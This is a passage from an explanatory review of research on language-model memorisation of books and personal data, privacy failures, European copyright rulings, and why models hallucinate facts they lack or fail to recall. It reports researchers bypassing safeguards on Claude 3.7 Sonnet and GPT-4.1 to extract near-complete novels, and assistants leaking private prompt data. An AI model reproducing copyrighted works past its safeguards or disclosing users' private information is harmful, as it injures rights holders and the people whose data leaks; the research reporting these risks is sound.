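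By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. The threshold is based on one newer book, so it could be too low, but when the researchers required probabilities 100,000 times higher, the figure for *The Da Vinci Code* only fell to 55.6%.

Much less of the book was extractable. A passage right at the threshold would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries, which at a thousand tries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Passages with a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 tries covered 12.3% of the book, or 18.7% if up to five tokens could differ.

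Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticises a paper that reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The criticised paper counted matches as short as five words, although the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Its prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages. In one of its control experiments, which used a model fine-tuned on synthetic stories, the measure still gave 19.4% for *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. Cooper made the criticism public because people involved in copyright lawsuits wanted to cite the 85–90% figure.

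### Whole books from commercial models

Commercial chatbots have safeguards that open models lack, so results from Llama don't necessarily apply to them. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter book.

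| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok continued the book when asked, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. GPT-4.1 then refused to continue past the first chapter, so the 4.0% of the book extracted from it is weak evidence of how much its weights contain.

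The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. Harry Potter isn't typical either. Most attempts recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% of three other books, including Orwell's *1984*. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training, and none of the four models could continue it even approximately.

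All four models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But the experiment shows that a commercial model can store an entire novel and reproduce it almost intact.

### Repetition and model size

Harry Potter is an extreme case of repetition, since copies and long quotations are all over the web. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) had already found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to reproduce a passage if it appears many times in the training data. Newer work supports both findings.

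*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compared 20 open models from six families, with up to 32 billion weights. Within a family, the share of passages that a model reproduced rose steadily with the logarithm of its size. Larger models also memorised texts that occurred less often. Ordinary prose made up 5.5% of the passages memorised by the 1-billion-weight version of Pythia and 8.6% of those memorised by the 12-billion-weight version. Most of the rest was code and other highly structured text.

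Differences between families were much larger, up to a hundredfold. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, reproduced nearly 10% of the passages, while the first OLMo models had the lowest rate. Part of this gap may arise because the next few lines of a routine program are often predictable. Chen and colleagues counted 32-token matches and had no unseen passages for comparison, so their count may include correct guesses. OLMo 3 reproduced a smaller share than OLMo 2 models of the same size, which the researchers put down to its larger training set. A bigger or better model therefore doesn't always memorise a larger share of its training data.

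*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes a 32-token passage from a book excerpt that occurred 128 times in the training data. After ordinary training, the model had a 0.71 probability of reproducing it. In the study's smaller models, which had about 1 billion weights, exact recall of randomly chosen passages was too rare to measure reliably. Hayes and colleagues looked at phone numbers that occurred several times in Pythia's training data. The more copies there were, the more of them leaked, and the more greedy decoding underestimated the leakage.

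### Is leaked personal data really memorised?

Most people's phone numbers and addresses aren't repeated 128 times, which is one reason to doubt that models leak them often. The low completion rates reported in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) are another. The study tested multilingual models with up to 13 billion weights on data in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens before an email address in its training data, the largest model completed the address correctly 1.08% of the time. For phone numbers, the rate was 0.23%.

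They then measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. This overlap averaged 0.90 for the addresses the model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. When they left out every case with an overlap of 0.5 or more, the success rate fell almost to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only one or two digits. If a prompt names Anna Kowalska and mentions her employer's website, a model can produce her email address from the usual pattern, even if the address was not in its training data.

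These results don't prove that the model guessed its correct answers, because it may have memorised answers that it could also have guessed. They do show that earlier studies had no good evidence of memorisation. The harm to Anna Kowalska is much the same either way, because a stranger now has her address. But the difference matters to the developer, because deleting her address from the training data won't stop a model from guessing it.

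Memorisation is easier to find after fine-tuning. Luo, Yu and colleagues trained an ordinary language model with 1.1 billion weights on the Enron emails once. Afterwards, 213 of 3,000 addresses (7%) had at least an even chance of appearing within 10,000 tries. The researchers had removed prompts that contained other email addresses, but names could still have helped the model guess. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the 1.08% above, which was measured with only one try per address.

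Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that the danger of verbatim recall from pretraining is overrated. A large model is usually trained on each page only a few times among trillions of tokens, and they cite evidence that text that appears fewer than four times poses no significant risk. They think fine-tuning is riskier because it uses less data, repeats it more often and may include users' conversations. They also classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025. About 92% dealt with either training-data leakage or protecting conversations from breaches and careless providers, and less than 8% dealt with how models infer, collect or pass on personal information while in use.

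That count shows where researchers have put their effort, but it doesn't measure how much harm each problem does. Mireshghallah and Li's argument from rarity is probably right for a private person whose address appeared once on a club's website, but it is weaker for anything that many pages have copied, as the results for books suggest. They themselves report that one month's archive of Common Crawl contained about 12,000 working passwords and access keys, and that 63% of them appeared on more than one page.

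### Four kinds of privacy failure

Verbatim recall is only one of the ways in which a chatbot can harm someone's privacy. The others have different causes.

| Failure | Where the information comes from | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | A training text | Stored content |
| Inferring personal attributes | Clues in the prompt, combined with general knowledge | Inference behaviour |
| Disclosure from the prompt | A document, message or earlier conversation in the prompt | Inference behaviour |
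| False statements about a real person | The model makes them up | Often both |

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) studied the second failure in *Beyond Memorization*. They gave language models Reddit comments and asked for personal details about the writers, such as where they lived and how much they earned. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one of their examples, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that points to Melbourne. The model needn't have been trained on anything about this person. If a tester invents a commuter who makes the same complaint, the model's answer will still be Melbourne, so the failure passes the carry-over test. The inference relies on general knowledge about traffic rules, which nobody would want to delete.

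Models that can search the web can also reveal personal data that is in neither their weights nor the user's words. Mireshghallah and Li describe a case in which ChatGPT's research tool found the name of somebody's cat in a comment hidden in the code of a web page. Websites often use such details in security questions for resetting passwords.

In the third failure, the model has private information in its prompt and reveals it to the wrong person. An assistant that manages someone's email might mention a medical appointment when it declines a colleague's invitation. If a tester removes the appointment from the prompt, the leak disappears, which confirms that the weights were not the source. Mireshghallah and Li cite an earlier test in which GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time, and ChatGPT 57%. Those models are several years old, but today's assistants have access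 to far more private information.

False statements about real people are hallucinations that can hurt the people they describe. For example, a model asked about a town councillor might invent a conviction for fraud. The training data would contain no record of this conviction to delete.

### Matching remedies to causes

Deduplication, or removing duplicates from the training data, takes little compute and reduces verbatim recall. But a program that looks for identical documents won't detect a paragraph quoted on a thousand different pages. Deduplication also leaves one copy of each text, which a large model may still memorise, particularly if the same text appears again in fine-tuning.

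Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. During training, the developer caps each record's influence on every change to the weights and adds random noise. In the simplest version of the guarantee, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any given outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger protection. If someone's address is in *k* records, the maximum factor grows to e^(kε). With ε = 1, the maximum is about 2.7 for one record and about 22,000 for ten, so differential privacy works best on data without duplicates. The noise also tends to make the model less accurate. According to Luo, Chen and colleagues, a 2023 study by Lukas and colleagues found that some personal data leaked despite differential privacy and despite scrubbing (removing names and numbers from the text before training).

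Neither method stops a model from guessing a user's home city or forwarding a private message. To limit guessing, developers can train the model to decline such requests, and users can give away fewer clues. The surest way to prevent disclosure is to keep the information out of the prompt. Mireshghallah and Li warn against giving one assistant access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send messages out. Removing any one of these makes a leak much harder.

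A deletion request obliges a company to remove a person's data from its files, and so from future training sets, but it doesn't change a model already trained on that data. Mireshghallah and Li note that Grok's developer can't remove user data from a trained model. Unlearning mostly suppresses content rather than removing it, as the previous section explained. Deleting a person's data also won't prevent hallucinations about that person, and could make them more likely if it removes correct information.

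An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it. It can catch an exact phone number or a long passage from a known book, regardless of why the model produced it, but it easily misses a paraphrase or a translation. To block particular people's numbers, the company would also have to keep a list of those numbers, which is itself a collection of private data.

### Are the weights a copy?

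Whether people can demand more than a filter depends partly on whether the weights legally contain personal data. European data protection authorities have given different answers. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a discussion paper that large language models don't store personal data. On that view, people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it by any means people are reasonably likely to use.

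GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians in Germany, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely found for GEMA. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025), the court held that the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in its answers were both reproductions in the legal sense. The German exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data but not the training itself. In the passages translated in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the court calls the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models" and says it need not decide how memorisation works in detail.

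GEMA also complained that the chatbot violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them, but the court dismissed that part of the claim, as PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) reports.

Days earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion on a similar question. It rejected the picture agency Getty Images' claim that Stability AI's image generator was an "infringing copy", because the weights don't contain or reproduce the pictures, as The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* explains. Two American judgments from 2025 found that training can be fair use, but Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in both cases failed to present convincing evidence that the models could reproduce their works.

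The Munich court repeated its view on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno over six songs, including "Mambo No. 5". According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work without keeping every detail. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages, but *KI-Urteil* (2026) adds that the court has not yet made a final decision on them.

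Neither Munich judgment was final at that point. OpenAI had decided to appeal in December 2025, and Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected the appeal to focus on whether memorisation counts as reproduction. Simple prompts were enough to extract the lyrics in that case, so the court did not have to rule on text that is memorised but practically impossible to extract. Most of what Llama 3.1 70B memorised from *The Da Vinci Code* is text of that kind. Under the European Data Protection Board's test, a model could presumably still count as anonymous if the personal data in it took 10²¹ tries to extract, but it might well not if an address took 459.

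## Hallucination when a fact is missing and when it is stored but not recalled

A chatbot that gives the wrong birthplace for a novelist may never have stored the right one, or may have failed to recall it. Researchers have tried to count the two cases separately, because a missing fact has to come from outside the model, while a different prompt or some further training may bring out a stored one. (Why the model answers at all instead of admitting doubt is a separate question.)

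### Errors made with and without the knowledge

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) label hallucinations HK− when the model lacks the knowledge and HK+ when the model has it. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

Each model first answered every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. The researchers assumed that the model had the fact if all six answers were right and lacked it if none were. They left out questions with one to five right answers.

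They then took the questions that a model had always answered correctly and asked them again with altered prompts. The mildest prompt only added an instruction to be factual and precise, along with one example. The harshest began with three other questions, each with a wrong answer. The models answered 4–12% of the original questions wrongly with the mildest prompt and 11–24% with the harshest. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but when told to be factual, it answered with the Arctic fox.

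Different models made these errors on different questions. When two models both had the knowledge, only 10–36% of the questions that either got wrong were missed by both. A developer therefore can't rely on a standard list of risky questions and has to test each model separately.

Adding a sentence that asked for factual answers regardless of any problems in the text corrected 9–51% of HK+ errors, depending on the model and prompt, but only 0.8–3.2% of HK− errors. This difference is partly built into the test, because the model had already answered every HK+ question correctly six times under another prompt, so many changes to the altered prompt might bring back some of the right answers. But the HK− result shows that asking for accuracy hardly helps when six attempts have already failed.

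Simhi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to distinguish HK+ errors, HK− errors and correct answers. The classifiers were right 60–70% of the time with the harshest prompt and about half the time with the others, compared with 33% for guessing. The activations contain some information about the cause of an error, but too little to diagnose a single answer reliably.

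### Sorting wrong answers by rewording the question

The questions that Simhi and colleagues left out, those a model answers correctly only some of the time, are central to the re-elicitation study by Kim and colleagues. It starts from a wrong answer and asks the question again in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and decoding settings. The label depends on the new answers:

- If any of them is right, the original error is a *semantic illusion*. Psychologists use this term for a mistake that people make when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many say two, although they know that it was Noah.
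- If all of them are wrong and none expresses doubt, the error is a *confabulation*, a clinical term for the false memories that some patients with brain damage report sincerely.
- If none is right but at least one expresses doubt, the researchers count the case as expressed uncertainty and not as a hallucination.

The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with questions from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, a deliberately difficult set from OpenAI. With ten paraphrases, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions. Nearly all the rest were confabulations, the 36% mentioned earlier. Allowing the models to answer "I don't know" removed most of the confabulations, but the share of semantic illusions hardly changed, at 64%.

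About three in five errors were on questions that the models could sometimes answer, though not often. For a typical semantic illusion, only about four or five of the 30 paraphrases produced the right answer. Kim and colleagues checked whether the paraphrases gave the answer away, and found that they made it no more probable on average. That check rules out hints, but some of the right answers could still have been lucky guesses.

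The labels were fairly stable across decoding settings. Llama's answers had identical wording only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time.

Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original question. Methods that estimate the model's uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Only the methods that bring in outside knowledge did much better on confabulations, at the 20% mentioned earlier.

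Confabulations can also be harder to detect. When the models could say "I don't know", uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations and 36% of the semantic illusions. These detectors gave their highest hallucination scores to answers that already expressed doubt, where users least need a warning. Detectors that use the model's activations did better on confabulations than those that relied on doubt expressed in the text.

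Researchers often don't check whether rewording the prompt would fix a hallucination. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers on hallucination in text, and 15% of them concluded that the model needed outside knowledge or retraining. Most of that 15% had never checked whether rewording would have been enough.

### What larger models store and recall

The main results of both studies come from models with at most 12 billion weights. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest available at the time. They classified facts instead of single answers, using WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each.

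One fact is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model encodes this fact, the researchers give it the article up to the word "bassist" and let it continue. They also give it the same passage followed by a question asking for the bassist's name.

They then ask four questions without the passage. Two *direct* questions ask for the bassist, one in the article's words and one in everyday language. Two *reverse* questions ask for the band in the same two ways. The other four questions are multiple-choice versions of these. Each model answers every question eight times and passes it if more than half of its gradable answers are right.

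A model *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two questions that include the passage. It *knows* the fact if it passes all four questions that don't include it. The researchers tested whether the model knows each fact both with and without *thinking*, in which the model writes out intermediate text before it answers. This gives five possible profiles, shown here with the percentage of facts in each.

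| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

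Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. With thinking, this fell to 11–12%. Of the facts that each model still could not state with thinking, GPT-5 had encoded 75% and Gemini 3 Pro 87%.

In the smallest Gemma model, by contrast, most failures came from missing facts (encoding failures). As model size increased from 1 billion to 27 billion weights, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Larger models store many more facts, but they don't recall all the additional ones.

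### How the definitions affect the gap

A model has to pass only one of two questions to encode a fact, but all four to know it. This would produce a gap even in a model that did equally well on every question. Suppose a model passes each question for 90% of the facts, and that passing one question has no bearing on passing another. It would then encode

1 − 0.1² = 99%

of the facts but know only

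0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

These figures are close to GPT-5's. The real effect must be smaller, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others. Calderon and colleagues' more detailed results give a better estimate. Of the facts that GPT-5 encoded, it knew about 65% without thinking, but it passed both direct questions for 82.9%. If knowing a fact required passing only the direct questions, the share that GPT-5 encoded but didn't know would fall from 35% to 17%.

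The researchers reached the same main conclusions with pass marks other than one half. That doesn't answer this objection, because they still used one question for encoding and four for knowing. But this difference can't explain why thinking helps, since the models answered the same four questions with and without thinking.

Another doubt is that a model might infer the missing fact from the passage, which typically has about 100 words. For example, a passage about a band formed in Glasgow in 1985 narrows down who the bassist could be. Calderon and colleagues chose answers that were hard to guess and switched thinking off for this test. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so a small model evidently can't guess most answers from the passages, but a large model may be better at guessing. Passages written after a model's training ended, like those used in the memorisation studies, would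 show how often it completes a fact that it can't have stored.

The choice of Wikipedia probably raises the encoding figures too, because developers value it as training data. Calderon and colleagues note that other sources may give different results, so the 95% figure may not hold for facts in local newspapers or product manuals. Other questions can also be much harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash encoded 91% of the WikiProfile facts, but *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with thinking turned off, the model correctly answered only 20.6% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a corrected selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. That low score could reflect missing facts, failed recall or both.

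### Rare facts

Language models have long done badly on obscure subjects, and researchers usually attributed this to limited capacity to store facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least and most visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages in their study. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

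Multiplying these rates gives the share of facts the model both encoded and recalled, which is about 60% for rare facts and 84% for popular ones. If the model had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, the 60% would have risen only to 63%. Missing facts therefore explain about 3 points of the 24-point gap, and weaker recall explains the rest.

The older explanation, that the fact is missing, still fits small models such as Gemma 3 4B, which encoded far fewer of the rare facts than of the popular ones. It probably also fits facts rarer than these, which come from Wikipedia pages, even if few people read them. Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appeared in training, because they measure how many people read a page, not how many copies of the text exist.

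### The reversal curse

A model that can name the bassist who helped to form Love and Money may fail to name the band when asked about the bassist. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described and named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. They used invented celebrities so that the models couldn't have seen the facts in earlier training. As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains, they fine-tuned the models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", always with the name first. When a prompt then gave the description, the right name was no more probable than a random one.

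The usual interpretation was that training on a fact in one direction doesn't teach a model the reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributed the failure partly to the training objective. On a reversed task, Llama, which learns to predict the next token, scored 0%, while GLM, which learns to fill in blanks, scored about 80%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once in the normal order and once reversed, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact in the reversed copy. They found that this helped, and argued that even training on trillions of tokens doesn't solve the problem, because so many facts are rare.

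Calderon and colleagues regard the reversal curse as a failure of recall. Almost all of their models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer. When the same questions came with four options, nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. They conclude that the models have stored the association in both directions but can't always recall it.

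The multiple-choice test doesn't fully support this. If the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue, a model can start from each band and recall its members, which takes only the direct link from band to member. The right answer would then show that the model has stored the fact and can use it, but not that it has stored a link from Paterson to the band. Work on knowledge editing also suggests that the two directions can be separate, since editing one doesn't change the other.

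The disagreement is partly about what counts as a fact. If "Paterson helped to form Love and Money" is one fact, a model that gives it in only one direction has a recall failure. If each direction is stored separately, the reverse may be missing, and training on more text in that order would supply it. The invented celebrities are a clearer case of a missing reverse link, because the fine-tuning data never gave their facts in the other order, whereas a real band's history may appear in both.

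### The first token of the answer

Many failures of recall seem to happen at the start of the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. For example, if the answer is "Black Bourton" and its first token is "Black", the model has to produce "Bourton".

In English, starting answers of at least two tokens with the correct first token fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors. The share was 40–50% in all but the three weakest models, and it didn't shrink in models with 70 billion weights or more. Starting with a random token made every model less accurate. The hint worked best when the model had already ranked the correct token near the top. It fixed about two-thirds of the errors in which that token had ranked second to fifth, but less than a third of those in which it had ranked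 below the top thousand.

However, the first token also gives the model information about the answer. "Black" rules out nearly every village in England, so a model might finish the name without having linked the village to Maria Edgeworth. The hint seems to help more when it reveals more. In Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, it raised Llama 70B's accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, compared with 20.3 in English.

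Sok and colleagues therefore compared right starts to an answer with wrong ones that fit the same answer type and to which the model had assigned equal probability. The models continued the right starts more confidently, so they had evidently stored something that favoured the right answer, even though they hadn't produced it. The models could also use reasoning to correct most of the errors that the hint corrected.

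The method can't be used in a chatbot because someone has to know the answer first. When models tried different opening characters without this help, accuracy improved little because they still ranked their own wrong starts higher.

### Thinking before answering

Thinking can recover stored facts without such a hint. In models trained to think, Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall without thinking, compared with less than 20% of those it hadn't encoded. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. With it, GPT-5 gained 19 percentage points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the difference between them from 9 points to 2.

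With thinking, the models trained to do it also answered more questions correctly on nearly every attempt, even though most of these questions are simple and have no steps to work through. More varied answers would not explain this improvement, because they would give a model more chances to hit the right answer by luck but would not make it consistently right. Gemma models, which were not trained to think and were only instructed to reason step by step, found the right answer at least once for more questions but became less consistent.

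Gekhman and colleagues tested two better explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is that thinking gives the model more computation, since each extra token requires another pass through its layers. They replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was equally long. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another set of simple questions. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the length mattered, not just the switch to thinking mode. But beyond about 2,000 tokens, more repetition worsened results on SimpleQA Verified, and filler never helped as much as real reasoning.

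The other explanation for why thinking helps is that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to recall. A model asked where Oasis first played might write about the band's early days in Manchester, which makes "the Boardwalk" more probable. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. When the model had many attempts at each question, this short list recovered most of the benefit of thinking.

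The model generates the related facts itself, so they can be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them against web searches and found that reasoning with an invented fact was more likely to end in a wrong answer. In a simulation, choosing reasoning without false facts improved accuracy. Reasoning can therefore correct a recall failure, but it can also replace one hallucination with another.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models and found that they did not recall facts as well as they could by default. An explicit instruction to think step by step helped, although such models don't need one for mathematics or code. Reinforcement learning also improved their recall. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact without being a logical argument.

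### Reinforcement learning without new facts

Reinforcement learning can also improve recall when the model answers without reasoning first. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to give short, immediate answers and rewarded only correct ones. They removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions, so the training could not have taught the models the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

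| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 → 46.4 | 63.5 → 69.9 | 23.5 → 31.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22.8 → 36.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.4 → 34.1 | 49.4 → 59.9 | 17.0 → 22.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The average relative gain was about 27%, or about 36% excluding SimpleQA, where training made almost no difference. Accuracy on Natural Questions also rose by about 15 percentage points in a model with 72 billion weights.

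Before training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question. Of the questions that a model initially got wrong with greedy decoding, training corrected about 84% of those with at least 65 right answers in the sample, and about 52% of those with 9 to 16. It also corrected 6–13% of those with none. On Natural Questions, a trained model succeeded in one or two attempts about as often as the untrained one did in 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, the difference between them mostly disappeared.

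Most of the improvement therefore came from raising the probability of answers the models could already produce. Some of it may come from learning what kind of answer the grader accepts, but supervised fine-tuning should teach that too, and it left Llama's score on Natural Questions almost unchanged at 29.5%. Models trained on one set of questions also improved on others. When people checked a sample of the grading, they agreed with the automatic grader more often after the training than before it.

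Since the training didn't include the tested facts, it must have changed something general about how the models produce answers. By the definitions used here, many of the errors it corrected therefore came from inference behaviour. More training on each fact might also have corrected them.

Yang and colleagues attribute the failure on SimpleQA to a lack of rewards, because the models almost never answered correctly. Another of their results supports this, since Llama improved only from 30.2% to 32.1% on Natural Questions when they required the exact expected wording, which also made rewards rarer.

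But some questions that seem hopeless are very useful for training. Yang and colleagues trained models only on questions for which all 128 sampled answers had been wrong, which made up about 18% of the data. On average, this produced 83% of the improvement gained by training on the full data. Right answers occasionally appeared during training, and the reward made them more common. So 128 wrong answers don't show that a fact is missing.

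A shortage of rewards probably doesn't fully explain the SimpleQA results. If it did, a model could learn to recall facts better by training on easier questions, where rewards are plentiful, and then improve on SimpleQA too. Yang and colleagues report clear gains from training on one set and testing on another, but only for pairs that did not include SimpleQA. This suggests that models of this size lack many of the answers. For comparison, Gemma 3 4B failed to encode 57% of the WikiProfile facts, even though those facts come from Wikipedia.

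Larger models may have stored more of the facts needed to answer SimpleQA questions. When Gekhman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B many attempts at each question in SimpleQA Verified, thinking nearly doubled the share of questions that it answered correctly at least once. The same wrong answer to a SimpleQA question could be a recall failure in a large model and a missing fact in a small one. Better recall would not help the small model, which would need to get the fact from further training or from a document in the prompt.

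## Supplying a missing fact by fine-tuning or by retrieval

Fine-tuning a model on a missing fact makes the fact available in every later conversation, but it can worsen the model's answers about other facts. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged, but it works only if the software finds the right document and the model uses it.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Schulman predicted that training a model on answers it has no basis for would teach it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pretrained, and simple questions about people, places and works.

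To find out which facts the model had stored, the researchers asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers each time. They called a fact unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, and about 36% of the facts met this definition. Some of these may only have been hard to recall, but most were probably missing, because the model still got at most 3.2% of them right after fine-tuning on other questions.

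The researchers then built training sets of equal size in which the share of unknown facts ranged from none to all. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. By 50 passes it had learned everything, and its accuracy on the test questions had fallen. A simple formula fits the results well:

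accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

Much of the loss was on facts the model could recall before fine-tuning. When it was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on questions that greedy decoding had always answered correctly before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

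Stopping early avoided most of the harm, and so did removing the unknown examples. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". At the peak, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered about 36% of all the questions correctly, down from 43% before the change, but the share it answered wrongly fell from 57% to about 22%.

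### Learned guessing or interference

Gekhman and colleagues attributed the harm to the model learning to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support. In their tests, the harm spread to kinds of question that were not in the training data. Training on "Where is X located?" questions whose answers the model didn't know could make its answers to "Who founded Y?" worse, as one would expect if it had learned a general habit.

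However, a habit of guessing doesn't easily explain why a model gets a stored fact wrong. Without the "I don't know" examples, the model already answered every test question at the peak, so it can't have answered more of them after that.

Longer answers are a better place to look for such a habit, because the model can choose what to include. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the example answers in a real fine-tuning dataset into single claims. Before any fine-tuning, they asked Qwen 3 4B five questions about each claim to see whether the model could recall it. They then made three versions of the dataset, in which the model could recall all, half or none of the claims that required knowledge. After training on each version, the model wrote short biographies of 500 people, which the researchers checked against Wikipedia.

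| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals to write a biography | Claims that Wikipedia supports | Share of all checked claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three versions of the training data contained 302 example refusals, but only the model trained on known claims often declined to write about people it had little stored information about. The other two were also trained on answers full of claims they couldn't recall, and they mostly wrote something. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to guess. However, the model trained on known claims also gave over a third fewer correct claims than the one trained on 50% known claims. The harm didn't rise in proportion to the share of unknown claims, since the versions with 50% and 0% known claims did about equally badly.

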